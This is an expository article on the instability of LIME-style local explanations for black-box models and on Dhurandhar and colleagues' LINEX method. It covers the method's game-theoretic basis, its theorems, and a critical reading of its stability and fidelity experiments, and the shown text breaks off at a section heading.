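# Amit Dhurandhar's locally invariant explanations and the stability of local explainers

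## Why can two nearly identical cases get different explanations?

A machine-learning model that scores loan applications may combine dozens of figures in ways that nobody can follow. Researchers call it a black-box model when they can submit inputs and see outputs but cannot look inside. Some methods explain such a model's behaviour as a whole, while others give local explanations, which each cover one prediction. The best-known local method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016. A well-documented weakness of LIME is that it can give different explanations when run twice on the same case, or once on each of two nearly identical cases.

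Amit Dhurandhar of IBM Research has worked on this weakness for several years. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method called LINEX, which builds several artificial datasets around a case and determines the explanation through a competition between them. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2023.

Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a 46% chance of repaying, and the bank requires 50%. A local explanation attaches a signed weight, or attribution, to each feature, such as +0.12 for salary, −0.07 for existing debt and +0.01 for years in the job. The applicant can infer that a higher salary or a smaller debt would help. Changes that people can make to their own features to get a different decision are called recourse, and Dhurandhar and colleagues want explanations that could support it. Their example of failure is an explainer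 that recommends a higher salary to one loan applicant and a lower salary to another with a very similar profile. Such an explainer lacks what they call unidirectionality, which means that a feature's attribution keeps the same sign between runs and between similar inputs. Stability is a broader property that also covers how little the attributions change in size.

### How LIME arrives at its weights

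For the loan applicant, LIME works as follows.

1. It makes artificial applicants by randomly changing the real one's values: a slightly higher salary, less debt, two years in the job instead of four. These points form the perturbation neighbourhood.
2. It submits every artificial applicant to the black-box model and records the score.
3. It gives each artificial applicant a weight that shrinks with distance from the real one.
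4. It fits a linear model to the scores. Errors on heavily weighted points cost more, and a penalty keeps the model simple, for instance by limiting it to a few features.
5. It reports the coefficients of the linear model as the attributions.

In symbols, LIME solves

$$\hat{w}(x)=\arg\min_{v}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_x(z_i)\,\bigl(f(z_i)-v^{\top}z_i'\bigr)^2+\Omega(v),\qquad \pi_x(z_i)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z_i)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

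Here $x$ is the case to explain, $f$ is the black-box model, and $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are the $n$ perturbed points. The vector $z_i'$ describes $z_i$ in the terms the explanation uses, such as "salary in the top quarter" for a table or "this patch is visible" for a picture. The vector $v$ holds candidate coefficients, and $\hat{w}(x)$ holds the chosen ones. $D$ measures distance. The kernel width $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight $\pi_x$ falls off with distance, and $\Omega(v)$ is the penalty on complicated explanations. For pictures the usual penalty is $\lambda\lVert v\rVert^2$, the sum of the squared coefficients times a constant $\lambda$.

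The linear model only approximates the black-box model $f$. Its fidelity is how closely it reproduces $f$'s outputs. Many papers report fidelity as $R^2$, which is 1 when the linear model matches $f$ perfectly and 0 when it does no better than a constant guess.

### Sampling, settings and the model itself

The random draw in step 1 is enough to change an explanation. Two runs on the same applicant use different artificial applicants, so the coefficients differ. Two nearly identical applicants also get separate draws, so their explanations can differ for that reason alone. Using more perturbations reduces the noise, but each one requires a query, and Dhurandhar and colleagues point out that a cloud provider may charge for every query.

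LIME's settings can also change its explanations. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, cite a theoretical result by Damien Garreau and Ulrike von Luxburg that a different kernel width can make the coefficient of an important feature vanish. For images, the user must also choose how to divide the picture into patches. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, reran LIME on scanned invoices, budgets and forms and measured whether the runs ranked the patches in the same order (1 means the same order every time). Agreement was 0.43 with a standard method for dividing photographs and 0.98 with a four-by-four grid. Using fewer patches leaves fewer coefficients to estimate, so the same number of perturbations estimates them more precisely.

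A change in an explanation that seems to come from a setting can be noise. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares the effect of sorting numerical columns into bins with the effect of running LIME again. Binning changed the attributions in all six conditions, but the change exceeded LIME's variation between runs in only two.

Then there is the model. Amoukou and Brunel give an example that fits in one line:

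$$f(X)=(a_1X_1+a_2X_2)\,\mathbb{1}_{X_6\le 0}+(a_3X_3+a_4X_4)\,\mathbb{1}_{X_6>0}.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the model uses features 1 and 2 when feature 6 is at or below zero, and features 3 and 4 when it is above. Two nearly identical applicants on opposite sides of that threshold should therefore get explanations with no feature in common. An explainer that gave both the same explanation would be stable but wrong about at least one of them. LIME has trouble even with one applicant here because its perturbations can land on both sides of the threshold, and Amoukou and Brunel found that it has difficulty identifying the features that matter locally.

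Comparing one explanation from each of two neighbouring cases therefore cannot show whether the explainer is noisy or the model applies a different rule to each case. One has to rerun the explainer on each case first.

### What a narrow kernel does

In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) traced much of LIME's instability on pictures to the kernel width. Each perturbation of a picture hides a random selection of patches, typically about half. With 20 patches and LIME's default width of 0.25, a perturbation that hides ten patches gets a weight of $e^{-160}$, or about $10^{-70}$. One that hides a single patch gets about $10^{-7}$, and the chance that a random perturbation hides at most one is about 2 in 100,000. A run of 2,000 perturbations will therefore usually contain none with a meaningful weight. The penalty $\lambda\lVert v\rVert^2$ then dominates the objective and pushes every coefficient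 towards zero, so which patches rank highest depends on the random draw.

Tan and colleagues measured how much LIME's explanations changed across ten random seeds for each of 100 ImageNet photographs. They compared the lists of top features using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. For the top 20 patches, the index was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 perturbations. Switching off the distance weights made LIME more stable at narrow kernel widths, which is evidence that the weights contribute to the instability.

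Their remedy, GLIME, draws perturbations close to the input and weights them equally. One variant, GLIME-Binomial, converges to the same explanation as LIME. In the paper's theorems, the number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy includes a factor of $2^{8d}$ for LIME, where $d$ is the number of patches, but no factor exponential in $d$ for GLIME-Binomial. LIME may need far fewer samples in practice than the theorem requires, but the experiments also favor GLIME, whose explanations were stable with 200 to 400 samples.

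GLIME-Binomial keeps each patch visible with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, which is about 0.9999999 at the default width. For a 20-patch picture, a run of 400 perturbations then has roughly one chance in a thousand of hiding any patch. When no patch is hidden, the regression is fitted to 400 copies of the original picture and always spreads the weight evenly over the patches. Taken at face value, the formula implies that some of the stability at that width comes from having nothing to estimate. The variant GLIME-Gauss avoids this problem by adding random noise to the picture itself.

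The diagnosis also doesn't carry over easily to loan applications. For tables the standard width is $0.75\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is now the number of features. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026) used this width in their tests for *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*. With ten features, a perturbation that moves every feature by a full standard deviation keeps a weight of about 0.17, which is small but far from negligible. In the same tests, GLIME was less stable than LIME on all four tabular datasets and on handwritten digits. It was more stable only on ImageNet photographs, where it scored 0.92 to LIME's 0.70.

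### How far LIME's explanations move

Recent measurements of LIME's stability range from poor to almost perfect. In *ITL-LIME*, Raza, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran LIME five times on each of 40 cases per dataset, using two small datasets of diabetes records and two of student depression records. For a neural network on 763 patient records from the Virgin Islands, the Jaccard score for the top three features was 0.79. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) tested ordinary linear LIME on eight tabular datasets, and their stability score was always at least 0.98. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) found intermediate stability on photographs.

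| Study | Explained model and data | What the score compares between runs | LIME's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raza and colleagues | Support vector machines and neural networks, four health datasets | Overlap of the top 3 features | 0.79–0.92 |
| Chugh and colleagues | Random forests on four tabular datasets, neural networks on two image datasets | Overlap of the top 5 features | 0.65–0.77 |
| Bouyahia and Kalogeratos | Neural networks, eight tabular datasets | Direction of the whole list of attributions | 0.98–1.00 |
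| Lindl and colleagues | Neural network, 100 photographs | Ranking of the 10 weightiest patches | 0.89 |
| Telnoff and colleagues | Neural network, scanned documents | Ranking of all patches | 0.43–0.98 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the scores. Two top-three lists that differ in one feature share two of the four features that appear in either list, so their Jaccard score is 0.5. An average of 0.79 would result if about four in ten pairs of runs disagreed on one feature and the rest agreed completely. That is a lot of disagreement for somebody who wants to know which three things to work on.

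Bouyahia and Kalogeratos used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of attributions and depends mostly on the largest entries. Suppose one run gives four features the attributions 1, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.02, and the next run gives them 1, 0.02, 0.08 and 0.10. The cosine similarity is 0.99, but the Jaccard score for the top three features is 0.5. A cosine close to 1 therefore does not contradict the 0.79.

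Stability also varies with the model being explained. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) applies one LIME-based stability index to several kinds of model. On German Credit, a standard dataset of loan applicants, the index was 0.79 for a random forest and 0.64 for LightGBM, another method that combines many decision trees. The number of runs seems to matter less, at least for some scores. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) proposes a measure that changed little with the number of runs, although five runs gave somewhat inflated values on one dataset.

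Bouyahia and Kalogeratos gave LIME near-perfect stability scores, but they write that such stability is "often a byproduct of the surrogate's inflexibility". The surrogate is the simple model that stands in for the black box. A linear surrogate has little room to fit the quirks of a particular sample. On California house prices, linear LIME scored 0.999 for stability but had an $R^2$ of 0.30, so its explanations were consistent but missed most of what the model did.

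Inflexibility can produce stability, but that explanation is only partly convincing. Linear LIME was just as stable on a dataset of diabetes progression, where its $R^2$ was 0.89. When the same authors replaced the line with a much more flexible decision tree, stability on the house prices stayed at 0.999 while $R^2$ rose to 0.89, so a flexible surrogate can evidently be stable too.

The same study also comes closest to separating noise from real differences between cases. Besides rerunning LIME on one input, it compared each explanation with those of the two nearest real cases, using a score called regularity. For linear LIME, regularity ranged from 0.65 to 0.98. On images of handwritten digits, explanations agreed at 0.98 across reruns but only 0.65 across neighbours, a gap too wide for sampling noise to explain. The scores don't show whether this is because the network really treats neighbouring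 digits differently, because the nearest neighbour in a space of 64 features is not very near, or because a linear model that fits this badly ($R^2$ of 0.24) changes from one place to the next.

### Remedies before and beside LINEX

The simplest remedy is to average LIME's explanations over several resampled neighbourhoods. Dhurandhar and colleagues compare LINEX with this procedure, smoothed LIME, which they label S-LIME. Zhengze Zhou, Giles Hooker and Fei Wang use the same name for a different method, which uses a statistical test to decide how many perturbations a stable explanation needs.

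Better sampling makes each query more informative. EAGLE, a method by Chugh and colleagues, picks perturbations that stay close to the input and should most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients. On German Credit, its top-five overlap was 0.78, compared with 0.65 for LIME.

Bayesian variants start with prior beliefs about the coefficients and update them using the samples. One such variant, BayLIME, scored between 0.95 and 1.00 in tests by Raza and colleagues, but Chugh and colleagues measured only 0.68 on the German Credit dataset.

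Other methods replace random perturbations with realistic neighbours. MeLIME generates them, MAPLE selects them from the data, and DLIME fits its linear model to real records from the same cluster as the case. DLIME should give the same answer every time, and both Raza and colleagues and Bouyahia and Kalogeratos score it at exactly 1, but Chugh and colleagues report 0.12 for it on German Credit. Their version must contain some randomness that the others lack, and a gap that large is a reason to be wary of comparing any method's scores across papers. Realistic neighbours also don't guarantee stability. When Lindl and colleagues filled the hidden patches of photographs with plausible generated content instead of a flat colour, agreement between runs fell from 0.89 to 0.85 with one image generator and to 0.72 with another.

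A stable explanation may still misrepresent the model around the input. Dhurandhar raised this concern in a NeurIPS 2022 paper, *Is this the Right Neighborhood?*, which examines whether explainers sample a neighbourhood in which a linear approximation is faithful at all. In Amoukou and Brunel's threshold model, for example, if the perturbations cross the threshold, averaging and extra samples will stabilise the coefficients at a blend of two rules, even though the model never uses that blend to score an applicant.

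## How does LINEX decide which features to keep?

Averaging LIME's explanations over several neighbourhoods can leave a weight on a feature that raises the score in one neighbourhood and lowers it in another. Dhurandhar and colleagues designed LINEX to drop such features. The idea comes from research on models that do well on their training data but fail on data from elsewhere.

### Cows, camels and invariance

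*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates that problem with a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the training photographs show cows in green pastures and camels in deserts. The network can reach a low training error by labelling every green landscape a cow and every beige one a camel, but it then fails on a cow standing on a beach.

Their remedy requires several datasets gathered under different conditions, which they call environments. Cows may stand on grass in 80% of the photographs from one region and, say, 40% of those from another. The link between grass and cows then varies with the region, while the link between the animal's shape and the label does not. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) searches for a predictor that is the best available one in every environment at once. For linear models the problem is

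$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_{e}R_e(w^{\top}\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{v}R_e(v^{\top}\Phi)\;\text{ for every environment } e.$$

$R_e$ is the average squared error in environment $e$. The matrix $\Phi$ transforms the input features, for instance by removing the background colour, and $w$ holds the coefficients on the transformed features. The constraint largely determines which features $\Phi$ keeps. If $\Phi$ left the grass in, the best weight on grass would differ between the two regions, so no single $w$ could be optimal in both.

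Agreement between a few environments does not guarantee good predictions in new ones. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple example in which IRM selects an invariant predictor that does worse on new data than another invariant predictor would. The available environments therefore matter a lot, and even more so for LINEX, which has to create its own.

IRM is also hard to compute because its constraint contains another optimisation problem. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which Dhurandhar wrote with Kartik Ahuja and two others, recast it as a game. Each environment gets its own vector of coefficients, and the predictor is the sum of these vectors. The vectors are the game's "players". An optimiser updates one vector at a time to reduce the error in that vector's environment, while the others stay fixed. At a Nash equilibrium, no such update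 can reduce the error. The equilibria of this game yield the same predictors as IRM's constraint, but the paper did not prove that the updates ever reach an equilibrium.

### Why the coefficients need a bound

In *Linear Regression Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar (2020) studied the simplest version, with two environments, linear regression and no transformation of the features. Suppose separate regressions give a feature a coefficient of 3 in the first environment and 1 in the second. Both blocks start at zero. The first update sets block 1 to 3, and the second sets block 2 to −2, which brings the sum to 1. Block 1 then rises to 5 to bring the sum back to 3, block 2 falls to −4, block 1 rises to 7, and so on forever.

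Ahuja and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the separate fits differ, because an equilibrium would need a sum equal to both fits at once. They solved the problem by capping the absolute value of every coefficient in every block. A 1952 theorem by Gérard Debreu then guarantees that an equilibrium exists, and they could write it down explicitly.

They tested the cap on synthetic data with two features, one a cause of the outcome and the other an effect of it. A predictor that stays accurate when conditions change should use only the cause, so the ideal coefficients were (1, 0). Ordinary regression on the pooled data and the game without a cap both gave (0.34, 0.67). IRM gave (0.63, 0.44), and the capped game gave (0.95, 0.05).

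However, the capped game did badly on small datasets. In one test with ten features and 100 samples, its error was 7.98, compared with 1.16 for pooled regression. With 1,000 samples, its error was 0.43, compared with 1.12 for pooled regression. Unfinished training may explain part of the high error with 100 samples, because training used a fixed number of passes through the data, so smaller datasets got fewer updates.

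### What LINEX adds

Ahuja and colleagues wanted to predict real outcomes, and they assumed that somebody had collected data from different environments. LINEX starts with a single case and a black-box model, so it has to create its own environments, and it predicts the model's outputs. It leaves the features as they are, because a transformed feature might mean nothing to the person reading the explanation. It also caps the total size of the attributions (a sparsity limit), which pushes the weaker ones to zero and keeps the explanation short.

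The cap on each environment's coefficients comes from *Linear Regression Games*, which shares two authors with the LINEX paper. Dhurandhar and colleagues call the cap "one of our main novelties", but only its combination with the sparsity limit and its use to explain a single prediction are new.

LINEX creates its environments from one perturbation neighbourhood, which it can build as LIME does or with the realistic neighbours of MeLIME or MAPLE. Each environment is a bootstrap sample. LINEX picks points from the neighbourhood at random and puts each one back before the next pick, so some points appear several times and others not at all. The black-box model has already scored every point. The authors also mention clustering a larger neighbourhood into separate environments, but they did not use this in their main experiments.

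With $k$ environments $E_1,\dots,E_k$, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Set up one coefficient vector per environment, $w_1,\dots,w_k$, with every entry at zero.
2. For environment $i$, add up the vectors of all the other environments. Call the result $w_{-i}$.
3. On the points of environment $i$, fit a linear model to whatever $w_{-i}$ leaves unexplained:

$$w_i=\arg\min_{v}\sum_{z\in E_i}\bigl(f(z)-(w_{-i}+v)^{\top}z\bigr)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert v\rVert_\infty\le\gamma,\quad\lVert w_{-i}+v\rVert_1\le t.$$

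4. Go through all the environments in turn, and repeat the round until no vector changes by more than a small threshold.
5. Report the sum $w_1+\dots+w_k$ as the attributions.

The first constraint keeps every coefficient of the current environment between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$. The second is the sparsity limit, which applies to the sum of all the vectors. The absolute values of its entries may add up to at most $t$. In the experiments, the authors also weighted most neighbourhoods by distance, as LIME does, although the published formula omits these weights.

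### One feature, worked by hand

Two examples each have two environments, $\gamma=3$, and a sparsity limit loose enough to ignore. Separate regressions in the two environments give a feature the coefficients 3 and 1 in the first example and 3 and −1 in the second.

| After the update for | Fits 3 and 1: coefficients | Sum | Fits 3 and −1: coefficients | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
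| Environment 1 | 3 and 0 | 3 | 3 and 0 | 3 |
| Environment 2 | 3 and −2 | 1 | 3 and −3 | 0 |
| Environment 1 again | 3 and −2 | 1 | 3 and −3 | 0 |

In the first case, environment 2 needs a coefficient of −2 to lower the sum to its own fit of 1. Environment 1 would then need 5 to raise the sum back to 3, but its coefficient is already at the bound. In the second case, environment 2 would need −4, but the bound limits it to −3. The two coefficients cancel, so the feature drops out of the explanation. Averaging the separate fits would have given an attribution of 2 in the first case and 1 in the second.

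The updates can take much longer when the fits are close together. With fits of 1.00 and 1.01 and a bound of 1.01, each round moves the coefficients by only 0.01, so they need about a hundred rounds to settle. The stopping threshold may end the process earlier, but this does little harm because the sum is always near both fits.

### The theorem behind the example

Theorem 1 of the LINEX paper states the result for any pair of fits. Write $a_j$ and $b_j$ for the coefficients that separate, unconstrained regressions give feature $j$ in the two environments. LINEX then returns

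$$w_j=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } a_j \text{ and } b_j \text{ have opposite signs},\\ a_j & \text{if they do not and } |a_j|\le|b_j|,\\ b_j & \text{if they do not and } |b_j|<|a_j|.\end{cases}$$

This is the same closed form as Theorem 2 of *Linear Regression Games*. The LINEX version assumes that the features are independent of one another within each environment and that $t$ is at least $\gamma$ times the number of features.

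When the features are independent, each one can be treated separately. If they are also centred on zero, which an intercept can handle, the error in environment 1 is a constant plus a term for each feature proportional to $(s_j-a_j)^2$, where $s_j$ is the sum of the two environments' coefficients on feature $j$ and $a_j$ is environment 1's own fit. The corresponding term in environment 2 is $(s_j-b_j)^2$, where $b_j$ is that environment's fit. While the sum lies between the two fits, one environment's updates push it up and the other's push it down, until one coefficient reaches the bound. If the fits have the same sign, the environment whose fit is closer to zero can still adjust its coefficient to bring the sum to its own fit. If the signs differ, that would take a coefficient beyond the bound, so the two coefficients end at opposite limits and sum to zero.

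The assumption about $t$ makes the sparsity limit so loose that it has no effect. The theorem therefore describes LINEX without one of its two constraints. In most of their experiments, however, Dhurandhar and colleagues limited explanations to five features, including for US medical survey data with 32. The assumption of independence is also doubtful for realistic neighbours, since salaries and debts tend to be correlated.

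When the theorem's assumptions hold, the game is unnecessary because anybody could run two regressions, compare the coefficients and apply the rule directly. The game can only make a difference when features are correlated or the sparsity limit is active, which the theorem does not cover.

### How large must the bound be?

The proof also needs $\gamma$ to be large enough. According to Dhurandhar and colleagues, when two fits have the same sign, the output stays the same as long as $\gamma$ is at least the smaller fit's absolute value. A calculation not in their paper suggests that half of that is enough. With fits of 3 and 1 and $\gamma=0.5$, both coefficients go to 0.5 and their sum is 1, as before. With $\gamma=0.4$, both stop at 0.4 and the sum is only 0.8. When the fits have opposite signs, any positive $\gamma$ gives zero.

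The paper includes one experiment on this, using a flower from the Iris dataset, which records four measurements for each of 150 irises. Dhurandhar and his coauthors set $\gamma$ to 0.329, the largest absolute coefficient in either environment's fit. The attributions stayed the same when $\gamma$ was raised or lowered to 0.165, but shrank when it was lowered further.

The change at 0.165 probably doesn't confirm the looser condition, even though 0.165 is half of 0.329. The condition concerns the smaller of a feature's two coefficients, and 0.329 is the largest coefficient overall. For the looser condition to explain the change, some feature would need a final attribution of about 0.33, but the scale on the authors' plot is marked only up to 0.2. An attribution of about 0.165 would fit the authors' own, stricter condition. With neighbourhoods of only ten points, the features may also be correlated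 by chance, in which case neither condition has to hold exactly. This matters little in practice, because setting $\gamma$ to the largest coefficient satisfies both conditions.

### More than two environments

With an odd number of environments, LINEX returns the median of the separate fits. Environments with fits above the median end at $\gamma$, those below it end at $-\gamma$, and these cancel in pairs. With an even number, the outer environments cancel in the same way and the middle two follow the two-environment rule. Ahuja and colleagues had already worked this out for their game. They specify that when the middle two fits have the same sign, the result is the one with the smaller absolute value. The LINEX paper instead refers to the lower "numerical value", which would pick −3 over −1 and contradict its own theorem.

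The rule becomes less strict as environments are added. If three environments have fits of −1, 2 and 3, LINEX returns 2, even though one fit is negative. With ten environments, LINEX keeps a feature that has six positive fits and four negative ones. The attribution is zero only when the fits are evenly split between positive and negative. So LINEX requires every fit to have the same sign only when there are two environments, as in the main experiments. With an odd number of environments, and under the theorem's assumptions, LINEX gives the same answer as running LIME's regression on each environment and taking the median of each coefficient.

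### Real disagreement and sampling noise

The supplement to the LINEX paper gives an example with deliberately different environments. The authors built a function of two features that is flat, then rises abruptly and then falls gradually along the first feature, and rises gently throughout along the second. They explained a point near the top of the steep rise using two environments of points scattered around it, one with variance 0.5 and the other with variance 2.0.

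| Fit | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Environment with variance 0.5 | −0.033 | 0.098 |
| Environment with variance 2.0 | 0.084 | 0.102 |
| Both environments pooled | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| LINEX | 0.000 | 0.093 |

LINEX removed the first feature, whose effect depends on how far from the point one looks, and kept the second. The result for the second feature is slightly below the 0.098 that Theorem 1 predicts, possibly because of chance correlations between the sampled features.

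In the main experiments, however, both environments are bootstrap samples of a single neighbourhood. Theorem 1 defines the separate fits as averages over the distribution that generates each environment. Because both environments come from the same distribution here, the two ideal fits are identical and LINEX's ideal output is the ordinary regression coefficient. Any difference between the environments is due to random sampling. The authors do not discuss this inference from their definitions, but it casts doubt on their interpretation that LINEX eliminates features whose effect on the model's output changes direction near the case.

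An invented example shows how the interpretation can fail. Suppose a score rises by 3 for every unit of salary above an applicant's current salary and by 1 for every unit below it, so the slope is 3 on one side and −1 on the other. LINEX should catch this reversal. If the environments split the neighbourhood at the current salary, their fits would be 3 and −1, and LINEX would return zero. But a bootstrap sample mixes points from both sides, so its fit is close to the average slope of 1. With 500 points, the number used for the medical data, the fits from two such samples would almost never have opposite signs, and LINEX would keep the feature with an attribution of nearly 1.

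LINEX can also make the opposite error and drop a feature whose effect never changes direction. Suppose the score rises by 0.1 for every unit of salary, and also depends on the square of the distance from the applicant's current debt. If the perturbations of both features have variance 1 and the neighbourhood has ten points, the squared term adds so much noise to the estimated salary coefficient that two bootstrap samples would give it opposite signs about one time in three. LINEX would then drop salary.

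A black-box model normally returns the same score for the same input, so if it were exactly linear around the case, every sample with enough distinct points would produce the same coefficients. Disagreement between the coefficients therefore indicates that the model is nonlinear somewhere in the neighbourhood, but not necessarily along the feature that LINEX removes.

With bootstrap environments, LINEX mainly filters out coefficients that are small compared with their sampling error. If errors are roughly normal and a feature's coefficient in the full neighbourhood is zero, its estimates from two bootstrap samples have opposite signs half the time. The chance falls to 27% when the coefficient is one standard error from zero, and to 4% at two standard errors. For the Iris data, a bootstrap sample of ten points contains between six and seven distinct ones on average, and the regression has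 to estimate four coefficients from them, so there is a lot of noise to filter out. This filtering can make explanations more stable even if it seldom detects a real reversal in a feature's effect. To detect reversals more reliably, the environments would have to cover different regions or distances, as in the example with two variances.

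## Do the experiments show more stable explanations without a loss of accuracy?

If LINEX mainly filters out noisy coefficients, its explanations should be more stable than LIME's. Dhurandhar and colleagues tested it on two tabular datasets, two image datasets and one dataset of film reviews. Stability improved a lot on the smaller tabular dataset, somewhat on the images and hardly at all on the larger tabular dataset. LINEX matched the black-box models' outputs about as well as LIME did, but it was less accurate than MeLIME or MAPLE in several comparisons that used realistic neighbours.

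### The five metrics

Write $f(x)$ for the black-box model's output on a test case $x$, $g_x$ for the linear model that explains $x$, and $w(x)$ for its attributions. $T$ is the set of test cases. $N(x)$ is the exemplar neighbourhood of $x$, which contains the real cases closest to it. Two of the metrics measure fidelity:

$$\text{infidelity}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\bigl|f(x)-g_x(x)\bigr|,\qquad \text{generalized infidelity}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\frac{1}{|N(x)|}\sum_{x'\in N(x)}\bigl|f(x)-g_{x'}(x)\bigr|.$$

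Infidelity is the average gap between the model's output on a case and the output of that case's own explanation. Generalized infidelity uses the neighbours' explanations instead. In a loan example, generalized infidelity measures how well the linear model fitted around one applicant predicts the original model's score for a very similar applicant.

Infidelity is a weak test because it measures error only at the explained case. A linear model can give the right value at one point even if all its slopes are wrong. SHAP, a popular explainer whose attributions add up to the prediction by definition, scores 0.000 on three of the five datasets. The authors also consider generalized infidelity the better measure.

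Coefficient inconsistency is the average difference between a case's attributions and its neighbours':

$$\text{coefficient inconsistency}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\frac{1}{|N(x)|}\sum_{x'\in N(x)}\lVert w(x)-w(x')\rVert_1.$$

As printed, the formula adds up the differences over all features. But Dhurandhar and his coauthors call the result a mean absolute error, and their figures only make sense as an average. On the film reviews, for example, the score is about 0.0002, although single words often get attributions of 0.4.

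Class-attribution consistency compares the average explanation for a class with the average input in that class:

$$\text{class-attribution consistency}=\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}r(\bar{w}_y,\bar{x}_y).$$

Here $Y$ is the set of classes, $\bar{w}_y$ and $\bar{x}_y$ are the two averages, and $r$ is their correlation. For sandals, the score is high if the pixels with large attributions are also bright in the average sandal image.

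Unidirectionality compares signs. With $m$ explanations of $d$ features, and $w_j^{(i)}$ for feature $i$'s attribution in explanation $j$, it is

$$\Upsilon=\frac{1}{md}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\Bigl|\sum_{j=1}^{m}\operatorname{sgn}\bigl(w_j^{(i)}\bigr)\Bigr|.$$

For example, an explainer might give attributions to three features for each of four similar loan applicants. Salary's attributions have the signs +, +, + and −, which sum to 2. Debt has four minuses, which sum to −4, and years in the job has two of each sign, which sum to 0. Unidirectionality adds the absolute values of these sums and divides by the number of attributions, giving (2 + 4 + 0)/(4 × 3) = 0.5. When no attribution is zero, a score of 0.8 means that, on average, 90% of a feature's signs agree with the majority.

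### What the authors compared

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Black-box model | Perturbations per explanation | Neighbours compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | Species of 150 flowers | Random forest, 93% accurate | 10 | 3 |
| MEPS | Healthcare visits in 11,136 US survey records | Random forest, $R^2$ of 0.325 | 500 | 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Type of clothing in small grey pictures | Neural network, 87% accurate | 100 random or 500 realistic | 10 |
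| CIFAR10 | Object in small colour pictures | Neural network, 95% accurate | 100 random or 500 realistic | 10 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Sentiment of 10,662 film reviews | Naive Bayes, 75% accurate | 100 | 5 |

Dhurandhar and colleagues compared LINEX with LIME and smoothed LIME on random perturbations, with MeLIME on generated neighbours, and with MAPLE on selected neighbours. Smoothed LIME averages LIME's explanations over LINEX's two environments. Most scores are averages over five kernel widths, from $0.05\sqrt{d}$ to $0.75\sqrt{d}$. The margins of error reflect the spread between these widths, not between repeated runs.

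LINEX needs no more queries than LIME, and it uses slightly less data because its two bootstrap samples together leave out roughly one point in eight. It takes about 2.5 times as long as LIME, with 2.5 seconds against 1 for 30 IRIS explanations and 47 against 18 for 500 MEPS explanations. Smoothed LIME took 2.3 and 40 seconds. MeLIME is much slower, since its generator can take an hour to train on Fashion-MNIST.

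### The results

Dhurandhar and his coauthors count 40 comparisons, one for each available combination of dataset, neighbourhood type and metric. LINEX was significantly better in 21 and significantly worse in 5, and the other 14 showed no clear difference. IRIS, a dataset of 150 flowers, accounts for 15 of the 40 comparisons, and LINEX had the better average in 13 of those. IRIS therefore probably accounts for about half of LINEX's wins.

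| Dataset and neighbours | Method | Infidelity ↓ | Generalized infidelity ↓ | Coefficient inconsistency ↓ | Unidirectionality ↑ | Class-attribution consistency ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, random | LIME | 0.015 | 0.132 | 0.319 | 0.646 | 0.667 |
| | Smoothed LIME | 0.015 | 0.077 | 0.143 | 0.704 | 0.878 |
| | LINEX | 0.013 | 0.052 | 0.044 | 0.802 | 0.921 |
| MEPS, random | LIME | 0.158 | 0.214 | 0.005 | 0.981 | – |
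| | LINEX | 0.130 | 0.164 | 0.003 | 0.979 | – |
| MEPS, selected | MAPLE | 0.063 | 0.067 | 0.007 | 0.957 | – |
| | LINEX | 0.098 | 0.094 | 0.007 | 0.950 | – |
| Fashion-MNIST, generated | MeLIME | 0.001 | 0.277 | 0.007 | 0.769 | 0.327 |
| | LINEX | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.002 | 0.780 | 0.649 |
| CIFAR10, generated | MeLIME | 0.100 | 0.412 | 0.014 | 0.546 | – |
| | LINEX | 0.090 | 0.279 | 0.006 | 0.679 | – |

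On IRIS, averaging alone cuts LIME's coefficient inconsistency by more than half, and LINEX cuts the remainder by two thirds, while infidelity barely changes. With realistic neighbours on IRIS, LINEX reduces inconsistency from MeLIME's 0.219 to 0.024 and from MAPLE's 0.261 to 0.026. LINEX's best image result is on CIFAR10, where it beats MeLIME on stability and both fidelity metrics.

On MEPS, unidirectionality hardly differs between methods, and the scores can't come from the formula as printed. Each explanation used at most 5 of the 32 features, so if a zero attribution has a sign of zero, as it normally does, no method could score above 5/32, or 0.16. The calculation probably counted zeros as agreeing with one another. If zeros count as positive, the omitted features raise every score to at least 0.69, which makes it hard to tell good explainers from bad ones with this metric.

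LINEX had lower fidelity than MAPLE on the same data and was no more stable. Part of the fidelity gap may come from the number of coefficients. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out that standard MAPLE gives every feature a weight. If the experiments used that version despite their five-feature limit, MAPLE had 32 coefficients and LINEX had five.

### The loss of accuracy on clothing pictures

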